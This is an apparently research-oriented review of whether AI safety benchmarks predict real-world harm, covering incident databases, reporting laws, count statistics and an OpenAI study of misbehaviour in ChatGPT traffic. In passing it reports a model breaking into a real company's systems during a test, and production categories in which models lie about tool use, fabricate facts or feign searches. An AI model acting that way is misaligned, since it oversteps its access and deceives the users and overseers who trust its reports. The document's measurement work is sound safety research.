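Attribution is especially difficult for fraud and other deliberate misuse. The victim of a deepfake scam can't see which software made the video. Expert investigations may also fail to establish whether AI was responsible. In one case in the AI Incident Database, researchers linked OpenAI agents to a flood of malicious packages on RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but it had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

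Disclosure depends on who noticed the event and what they stand to lose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality rules may prevent professionals from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. Slow harms are even less likely to be disclosed, because something like a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce a specific event to report.

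The incidents a database records depend on where its compilers look. Journalists favour stories with deaths, novelty and human drama. Users of X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, so the Observatory probably finds more coding agents that delete files and fewer failures in health care or schools. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents. MIT researchers who classify that database's entries caution that the reports vary in quality and detail. Different databases therefore sample different kinds of harm, so a benchmark could predict the incident counts in one database and be unrelated to those in another.

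Incident databases differ in scope, so one may include an event that another excludes. One entry on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page concerns Claude Opus 4.7, which reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test because the company's web domain matched that of a fictional target. The entry gives the exact model version, which is rare and useful. However, the event happened during an evaluation, so the Observatory's rules would exclude it as an experiment. The AI Incident Database also includes a case that no language-model benchmark could be expected to predict, in which a police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

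### Harm to children as a test of benchmark categories

In an October 2026 study, Jiao and colleagues used their 1,331 incidents to examine what kinds of failure lead to recorded harm. Two researchers independently coded most incidents and then resolved their disagreements. They gave each incident at most one code for harm to individuals, at most one for wider social harm, and one for the failure most directly responsible.

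| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance or product design | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common failure, with 398 incidents, was violating contextual norms, which means using or deploying a system in a way that broke expectations about safety or suitability for a child's age. Malicious use accounted for 228 incidents. Among harms to individuals, 316 incidents involved the sexualisation of children and another 131 involved sexual exploitation. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model "can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm" through poor deployment or misuse.

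A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A long relationship with a chatbot can become dangerous even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a benchmark that scores one reply at a time could miss the problem entirely. A chatbot with a better refusal score would not necessarily have posed less risk.

The 15% of incidents coded as model failures is not an upper limit on the share that better-scoring models could prevent, because models also contributed to some incidents coded under other causes. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to create fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use, but the harm also required an image tool that would carry out the request, and a safety benchmark can measure whether a tool refuses such requests. In another case, Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate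 topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a violation of contextual norms, although a tester could have posed as a 13-year-old and checked the replies before release.

Recording only one main failure per incident makes this problem worse. Most harm has several causes, and choosing the one closest to the event often means recording the user's or deployer's action instead of the model's response. Agreement between coders was also modest. On a sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, two of the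 most common codes in the study.

The sample also mixes chatbots with recommendation algorithms, robotaxis, facial recognition and an AI system at a school that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Chatbot benchmarks aren't meant to cover those other systems, so a fairer test would keep only the incidents involving language models and check whether an existing benchmark contained a similar request for each one. Jiao and colleagues didn't do this or run any benchmarks. Their coded data also don't identify who developed or deployed each system, so nobody can use those data alone to check whether models with worse scores were involved in more of the incidents.

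The frequencies describe what reached the press and the courts, and the sources were mainly in English. Gradual dependence on a chatbot usually doesn't lead to a police investigation the way sexual images of identifiable classmates do. A single platform may also account for many of the incidents. The study is good evidence that recorded harm to children takes forms that many benchmarks don't cover. It can't show that benchmark scores fail to predict that harm, because a developer whose models refuse more harmful requests may also design safer products.

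### Legal duties and company disclosures

Governments have begun to require incident reports, which could reduce the bias from voluntary disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the Act's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days.

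California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also counts harm from catastrophic risks, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

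A developer usually knows which version of its model was running, so these reports could solve much of the attribution problem. They would still leave out most of the harm that safety benchmarks cover. If a chatbot helped someone write a scam or harass an ex-partner, that would not normally meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Developers also can't report what they don't notice, and when another company has built the model into its own product, users may complain only to that company.

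Little of this information will reach independent researchers. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, partly to protect trade secrets and security, and the EU's law requires authorities to keep sensitive information confidential. These protections may encourage frank reporting, but a regulator could hold a useful list of incidents by model while everyone else relies on newspaper stories and posts on X.

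Some companies publish incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a system for reporting AI misalignment and released six cases with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*; CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Four more from October involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

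A researcher who counted OpenAI's published cases soon after those two happened would have missed both. If incidents take months to emerge, recent models will look safer than they should, so a fair comparison has to count incidents over the same length of time after each model's release and allow for late reports.

Voluntary disclosure also makes open companies look worse. If one company publishes ten cases and a competitor publishes none, the competitor may have safer models, weaker monitoring or a policy of silence. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how much activity each company checked and how it decided what to publish. A developer that searches a random sample of its own logs can report both how many conversations it examined and how many failures it found. No public incident database offers both figures. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries of incident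 reports from 2027, but the law requires it to anonymise and aggregate the reports, so outsiders probably won't be able to match them to particular models.

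## Turning incident counts into rates

The number of incidents that a database records for a model depends on three factors:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability is the chance that such an event ends up in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that raw incident counts combine all three. A safety benchmark can reasonably aim to predict only the harm rate, since the other two depend on how popular a model is and who monitors it.

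In the invented example below, people use model A ten times as much as model B, but B causes three times as much harm per conversation.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B with more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected records | 10 | 3 | 9 |
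| Records per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If 5% of incidents are reported, A has 10 records and B has 3, so A looks worse. Dividing by the number of conversations corrects this and shows that B's incident rate is three times A's. But the correction works only because A and B have the same reporting probability. If journalists start following B closely and its reporting probability rises to 15%, B has 9 records and appears nine times as harmful as A.

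The incident rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose two chatbots respond equally badly to people in crisis, but one chatbot's users mention suicide three times as often. That chatbot has three times the harm rate per conversation but the same harm rate per conversation about suicide. The second rate is the better criterion for a benchmark of responses to self-harm, but calculating it requires usage data broken down by subject.

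### Why the count cannot separate the factors

Ten records could come from 200 harmful events with 5% reporting, 1,000 with 1% reporting, or 10 with full reporting. Statisticians usually start by assuming that harmful events happen independently at a constant average rate, so that their count follows a Poisson distribution. If each event also has the same chance of reaching the database, the number of records follows a Poisson distribution too, and its mean is the product of the three factors. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) points out that the assumption of full reporting will always fit such data. More records give a better estimate of the product but not of the individual factors.

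Researchers therefore need information from outside the counts. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, estimated tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil, where the official system misses some patients. Separate studies had estimated that the system detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in three successive years, which gave them a plausible range for the reporting probability. An AI developer could make a similar estimate by checking how many of the harmful events in a random sample of its logs also appear in a public database. The sample would have to be huge, because at model A's harm rate a million conversations would contain only about two harmful events.

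Another approach is to use a variable that affects reporting but not harm, such as press coverage. Stoner and colleagues warn that their method can't determine from the data whether a variable affects reporting or harm, so the researcher has to decide. A model's fame probably makes reporting more likely, but a famous model may also attract different users. Even if the researcher decides correctly, the estimates may be too noisy to be useful. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations with one variable affecting the event rate and another affecting reporting. They couldn't tell from the estimates whether the second variable raised or lowered reporting, however strong its effect was.

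If no outside information exists, a researcher can still calculate how far unequal reporting could change the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of bound for incident databases. In the example, the recorded ratio is 3. If the reporting probability for each model could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 15. Because that range includes 1, the researcher can't say which model is more harmful without narrowing it.

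Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare an incident database with nearly complete records. Companies that test the cars on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20. Some mismatch is expected because the database includes crashes outside California, leaves out most minor ones, and never has more than four incidents in a month. Still, its monthly counts gave almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling.

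### The noise in small counts

Suppose the reporting probabilities really are equal and the records show 10 incidents for A and 3 for B. The estimated rate ratio is 3, but chance alone could easily have produced 7 or 13 records for A, or 1 or 6 for B. Rose, Geist and Bruschettini (2025), in *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, give the standard error of the logarithm of a rate ratio as

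√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts. Here it is √(1/10 + 1/3), or 0.66. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the 95% interval on the log scale is 1.10 ± 1.29, which converts back to ratios from about 0.8 to 11. The records are compatible with B being slightly safer than A or eleven times as harmful. The formula is also rough for counts this small, and an exact calculation gives an even wider interval, from about 0.5 to 12.

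The formula doesn't include the number of conversations. A's 100 million conversations make its rate more precise only by producing more records, so a study of rare harms can cover a huge number of conversations and still give an imprecise rate. With 100 and 30 records instead of 10 and 3, the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.5.

These intervals allow for chance but not for unequal reporting. If B has 9 records because its reporting probability is 15%, the estimated ratio is 9 and the interval runs from about 3.7 to 22, which excludes the true ratio of 3. Collecting more records would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

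A count of zero needs different treatment because the formula would divide by zero. The rule of three used for clean test results also applies here, since zero records are compatible with an expected count of up to about 3. For a model with a million conversations and 5% reporting, the true harm rate could therefore be as high as 60 per million, ten times B's rate.

### Poisson regression and extra variation

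With more than two models, a researcher can estimate how the harm rate changes with the benchmark score. Poisson regression does this with the equation

log(expected records) = log(exposure) + a + b × score.

The term log(exposure) is called an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so a model with twice the use has twice the expected records, all else equal. The researcher estimates a and b from the data. Raising the score by one point multiplies the rate by e^b, so a positive b means models with worse scores have more recorded incidents per unit of use.

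Suppose A fails on 4% of a benchmark's prompts and B on 8%. With equal reporting, the rate triples over four points, so each point multiplies it by 1.32. If B's reporting probability is 15%, the multiplier is 1.73. Reporting doesn't appear in the equation, so b absorbs any tendency for reporting to rise or fall with the score. Journalists may pay more attention to models with a bad reputation, which would make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. But developers with better scores may publish more of their own incidents, which could hide a real link or even make it appear reversed.

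A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so a Poisson count that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Real incident counts usually vary more than that. One viral story can prompt many similar reports, one criminal group can cause a dozen incidents, and models with the same score can differ in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. If a researcher ignores this extra variation, the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

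Negative binomial regression allows for it. Each model's rate varies randomly around the value that its score predicts, following a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. The variance of the count is then

μ + αμ²,

where μ is the expected count and α measures the extra variation. If α is 0, this is the Poisson variance. If α is 0.5 and the expected count is 10, the variance is 60 and the standard deviation is 7.7.

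The extra variation adds roughly α per model to the variance of the log rate ratio. With 10 and 3 records and an α of 0.5, the interval for the effect of a score difference like the one between A and B widens from 0.8–11 to about 0.3–31. With ten times as many records, it would still run from 0.4 to 22. More incidents per model therefore help only up to a point, and after that the study needs more models. It also needs more models to estimate α, which can't be estimated from two counts. The same count model can form one layer of a hierarchical Bayesian analysis that combines several such studies.

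Abraham and colleagues used negative binomial regression on 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes are made, they measured exposure by the number of stars eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with older stars counting for less. They adjusted for public attention using Google searches for "deepfake". The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upward in March 2022. The shift remained when they changed α and how quickly old stars lost their weight. However, every version relied on GitHub stars, which reflect programmers' interest in a tool and may be a poor measure of how many people use it to deceive others. Abraham and colleagues say the results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools and shouldn't be read as a measure of risk.

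### Estimating missed incidents from overlapping databases

Capture-recapture can estimate how many events two databases have both missed. Ecologists developed the method to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turned up in a second catch. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, proposed it for event data whose sources miss some events. In its simplest form, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies to two lists of deaths, the estimate is

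total = (events in list 1 × events in list 2) / events in both.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 are in both. The second database therefore contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 200, although the two databases together contain only 88. With a small-sample adjustment, the estimate is 191 and the 95% interval is about 117 to 265.

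*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists the assumptions behind the method. The two lists must cover the same well-defined population, and researchers must be able to match their entries reliably. Every event must have the same chance of entering a given list. The lists must also be independent, meaning that an event's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other.

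AI incident databases break the independence assumption because they rely on many of the same news stories. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share a large part of their sources. In the French study, independence was plausible because different organisations had compiled the lists. Suppose there really are 200 AI incidents and the two databases still contain 60 and 40, but shared sources raise the overlap from 12 to 24. The estimate falls to 100, half the true total. Differences in severity also lower the estimate, since both databases are likely to include a death and miss a minor error.

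Matching errors can instead make the estimated total too high. The OECD monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story can create a second entry for an old incident. Unless researchers remove these duplicates, the list is longer and a smaller share of it matches the other database, which raises the estimate. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did much of the necessary matching in *Whose Risks Count?*. They used language models to help merge the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 distinct incidents, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. They did this to compare incidents with companies' financial filings, not to estimate how many were missing.

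A third list would help, because researchers can't check whether two lists are independent without another source, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. But another news database would add little independent information. Company filings aren't a practical alternative either, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents examined. Posts on X are more independent, but they mostly concern different kinds of events from those in the news, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

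To compare models, a researcher would also need a separate estimate for each. With 10 records for A and 3 for B, the overlap between two databases could easily be one incident or none. No version of the method can count harms that nobody noticed, because they could not have entered any database.

### Comparing trends when levels are unknown

Mengesha and colleagues ask whether harm per use is rising or falling, which lets them avoid estimating the reporting probability. If that probability stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when they divide one year's rate by the other's.

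They begin with a precise question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Mandatory crash reports |
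| 2 | A combination of partial sources | Surveys combined with company figures |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No usable public figures exist |
| 4 | Abstention | The plausible range exceeds a factor of 100, or experts can't agree |

A trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. Two other labels cover cases where exposure is falling, and a question is "unclassifiable" if its trends are too uncertain. Incident databases mainly provide a lower limit on harm.

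In their main case, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm led a chatbot to encourage it or fail to discourage it. A language model found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The harm count implied by those entries rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that weren't individual incidents, one on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one on a review of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Of the other ten, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and one covered a general warning from psychologists. Harm rose threefold if an analyst counts only the entries about individual people, and more than 50,000-fold at the top of the range for all 12.

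The main estimates came from usage data instead. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to estimated US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations to estimate that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

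This is a useful estimate of scale, and it shows how total harm can rise while each conversation becomes safer. But the fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. A researcher couldn't use the result to check whether safety tests predict harm, because a safety test is already built into the harm estimate.

Estimates are firmer when reporting is mandatory. US regulators received 537 reports of relevant self-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and "mitigating" received 91%. Mengesha and colleagues made no judgment about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams. Exposure is especially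 hard to measure for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed ones go unreported.

### An insurance index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) is a report on insuring AI agents. It tried to estimate an incident rate for the most advanced AI systems, similar to deaths per mile driven. No single source has the right counts, so the researchers combined several and looked only at growth from 2023 to 2025.

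Their incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts, moderation actions, and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which has double weight. To average series in different units, they divided each by its 2023 value where one existed.

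Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. By 2025 the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gave a figure between 11.2% and 30.9%. The ratio also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. In the exception, only the company disclosures remained in the incident index, and these had little data for 2023.

Trout and colleagues conclude that usage is growing much faster than incidents, but they don't claim to have measured the level of risk. They acknowledge that three annual figures are too few for a formal trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and claims that courts haven't decided. A company's figures can also rise because its detection has improved. Media attention can inflate the number of news reports, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting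 has a much larger effect, as individual failures stop being news.

That last bias would make AI look safer than it is. If the probability of an incident being reported had halved between 2023 and 2025, the ratio would have halved without any change in safety. Dropping one series at a time can't rule this out, because underreporting could affect several series at once. The reporting probability would have had to fall by about 80% to explain the whole decline, which seems a lot for two years, but a smaller fall could explain much of it.

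The result also depends on how usage is measured. Business spending grew 25-fold, partly because companies found new uses for AI, and the ratio of public incidents to spending alone fell to 8.7% of its earlier level. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller drop. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. These figures also combine all the models OpenAI was running, so they can't show whether the models with better benchmark scores caused less harm.

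## The closest direct test: benchmark scores against misbehaviour in real use

A developer can avoid the worst problems of incident records by grading the replies in a random sample of its own conversations. This gives a production misbehaviour rate, the share of a deployed model's responses that a grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for four OpenAI models and compared them with several forecasts, one of them from a safety benchmark. The researchers work at OpenAI, which also built the benchmark and the grader.

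An earlier paper, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed grading a developer's forecasts by showing it one set of test results and asking it to predict another. A developer that did badly would probably also fail to predict how its model behaves in use. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts directly against real use.

### The models, the traffic and the grader

The four models are the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The sample has about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others.

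GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The grader could also read the model's written reasoning when checking for these.

Williams and colleagues left out conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products. The worst conversations may be missing more often than ordinary ones, because someone planning a fraud, for example, has good reason to opt out of data sharing or use a Temporary Chat.

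### Three ways to forecast

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. To forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour, they took conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Their forecast for hate, for example, was the share of new replies that the grader labelled as hate. To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, they compared the forecast with the rate when GPT-5.2 regenerated its own replies in the same way.

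The benchmark, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates don't represent average use. To predict the direction of change, Williams and colleagues checked whether the benchmark failure rate rose or fell from one model to the next. To predict the size of the production rate, they fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the benchmark failure rate and the production rate for the three earlier models, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's production rate. They did this separately for each of the benchmark's nine categories of disallowed content.

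The third forecast was that each misbehaviour would be as common with the new model as with the previous one.

### Scores and rates for four models

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of Challenging Prompts on which the model failed. The second is the production rate per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 / 32.0 | 29.4 / 70.4 | 19.0 / 56.0 | 21.0 / 63.4 |
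| Hate | 11.7 / 11.4 | 15.9 / 38.0 | 2.1 / 17.8 | 5.7 / 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 5.4 / 69.4 | 6.6 / 53.0 | 3.9 / 88.7 | 6.7 / 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 / 2.4 | 8.7 / 9.4 | 0.9 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1 / 7.7 | 14.5 / 11.3 | 9.1 / 11.4 | 16.9 / 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8 / 35.2 | 4.1 / 19.7 | 2.1 / 24.9 | 2.9 / 15.9 |
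| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 / 31.0 | 16.3 / 23.6 | 7.7 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 / 5.6 | 7.2 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.0 | 1.3 / 3.7 |

Benchmark failure rates are much higher than rates of misbehaviour in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 0.06% of its replies to users. The benchmark scores also don't predict which categories of misbehaviour are more common in real use. Models failed more often on graphic violence than on sexual content, yet sexual content was several times as common in real use. Within a category, the scores might still predict which models misbehave more.

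Only GPT-5.4 has a score from before the traffic it is supposed to predict, so the scores for the other three models aren't really forecasts. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 match those in the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, which tested the latest versions of the older models, and Williams and colleagues recalculated the GPT-5 scores to make them comparable. All three models had already been in use for months.

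### Predicting the direction of change

Four models give three releases to predict, and nine categories make 27 cases.

| Cases | Number | Benchmark right | Simulation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| All except extremism | 24 | 16 | 17 |
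| At least 1.5-fold, except extremism | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The benchmark's forecasts were right in 16 of 27 cases (59%), or 54% for the larger changes. Coin tosses would get at least 16 right about 22% of the time, so this is little evidence that the benchmark predicts anything. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the benchmark failure rate rose in all eight categories where it changed, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 it fell in all eight. So the benchmark effectively made a single forecast for each of those releases. Changes in real use were more mixed, with five rates rising and four falling for GPT-5.1.

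The simulation's lead depends heavily on extremism. No model failed any of the benchmark's extremism prompts, so its scores were tied each time, and Williams and colleagues counted the ties as misses. This makes sense for a developer who wants a warning, since the extremism rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the benchmark score stayed perfect, but a tie isn't a wrong prediction. In the other 24 cases, the simulation was right only once more than the benchmark.

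The simulation looks better on the larger changes, which matter most. But developers can't use that subset in advance, because they don't know which rates will change by 1.5-fold until the model is in use.

Both methods missed one large change. They predicted less disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Changes in how people used ChatGPT may partly explain the rise. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to its models may have caused some of this variation. A benchmark score from before release can't reflect either kind of change.

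The benchmark's record for GPT-5.4 also depends on which published scores are used. In the next system card, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI revised the figures for some older models. GPT-5.2's reported failure rate went from 2.1% to 7.3% for hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% for sexual content involving minors, while GPT-5.4's rates stayed the same. With the revised figures, benchmark scores would have improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in both categories, although both kinds of content became much more common in real use. The benchmark would have been right in five of the nine categories instead of seven, and in none of the four with large changes.

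OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes an even bigger revision, lowering GPT-5.1's reported failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing from 16.3% in the GPT-5.4 card to 1.0%. OpenAI explains that it tests the latest versions of older models, and that its graders, policies and test sets change over time.

### Predicting the rate itself

The simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the three releases and all 20 categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for an actual rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

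The correlation is less impressive than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model, and most of a forecast's correlation comes from reflecting these differences. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts formally with a score called the negative log-likelihood,

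−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies, and K is the number that the grader labelled. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Being wrong by a factor of two costs more in a common category than in a rare one.

On this score, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average, so the study didn't support its main hypothesis (p = 0.66). A few common categories decided the result. The simulation did worst relative to the no-change forecast on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and the actual rate was 322. Without that category, the simulation would have been more accurate on average. It did best relative to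 the no-change forecast on lying about tools, where it predicted 198, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 65 and the actual rate was 207.

The largest proportional error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept users' requests the same, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. They concluded that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for later versions of the method, but a developer who relied on this version would have badly underestimated calculator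 hacking.

The benchmark did worse than the simulation on average and in six of the nine categories. This is partly because Williams and colleagues converted its scores into rates by fitting a slope and an intercept to only three models in each category, which leaves almost no protection against noise. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. For sexual content, the forecast was 54 and the actual rate was 110.

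The study doesn't directly compare the benchmark forecasts with a forecast of no change, but its figures allow the comparison. In this dataset, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have been more accurate than the benchmark forecasts on average, and in five of the nine categories. A larger set of earlier models might have produced a better formula for converting benchmark scores into forecasts.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

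Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose one that favours their own method. Preregistration guards against this by putting the predictions and tests on public record first. On 6 March 2026, six days before the start of the two weeks of traffic used for the test, Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, the 20 categories and three hypotheses. The hypotheses were that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, that it would beat the benchmark, and that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

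They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had already been released, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

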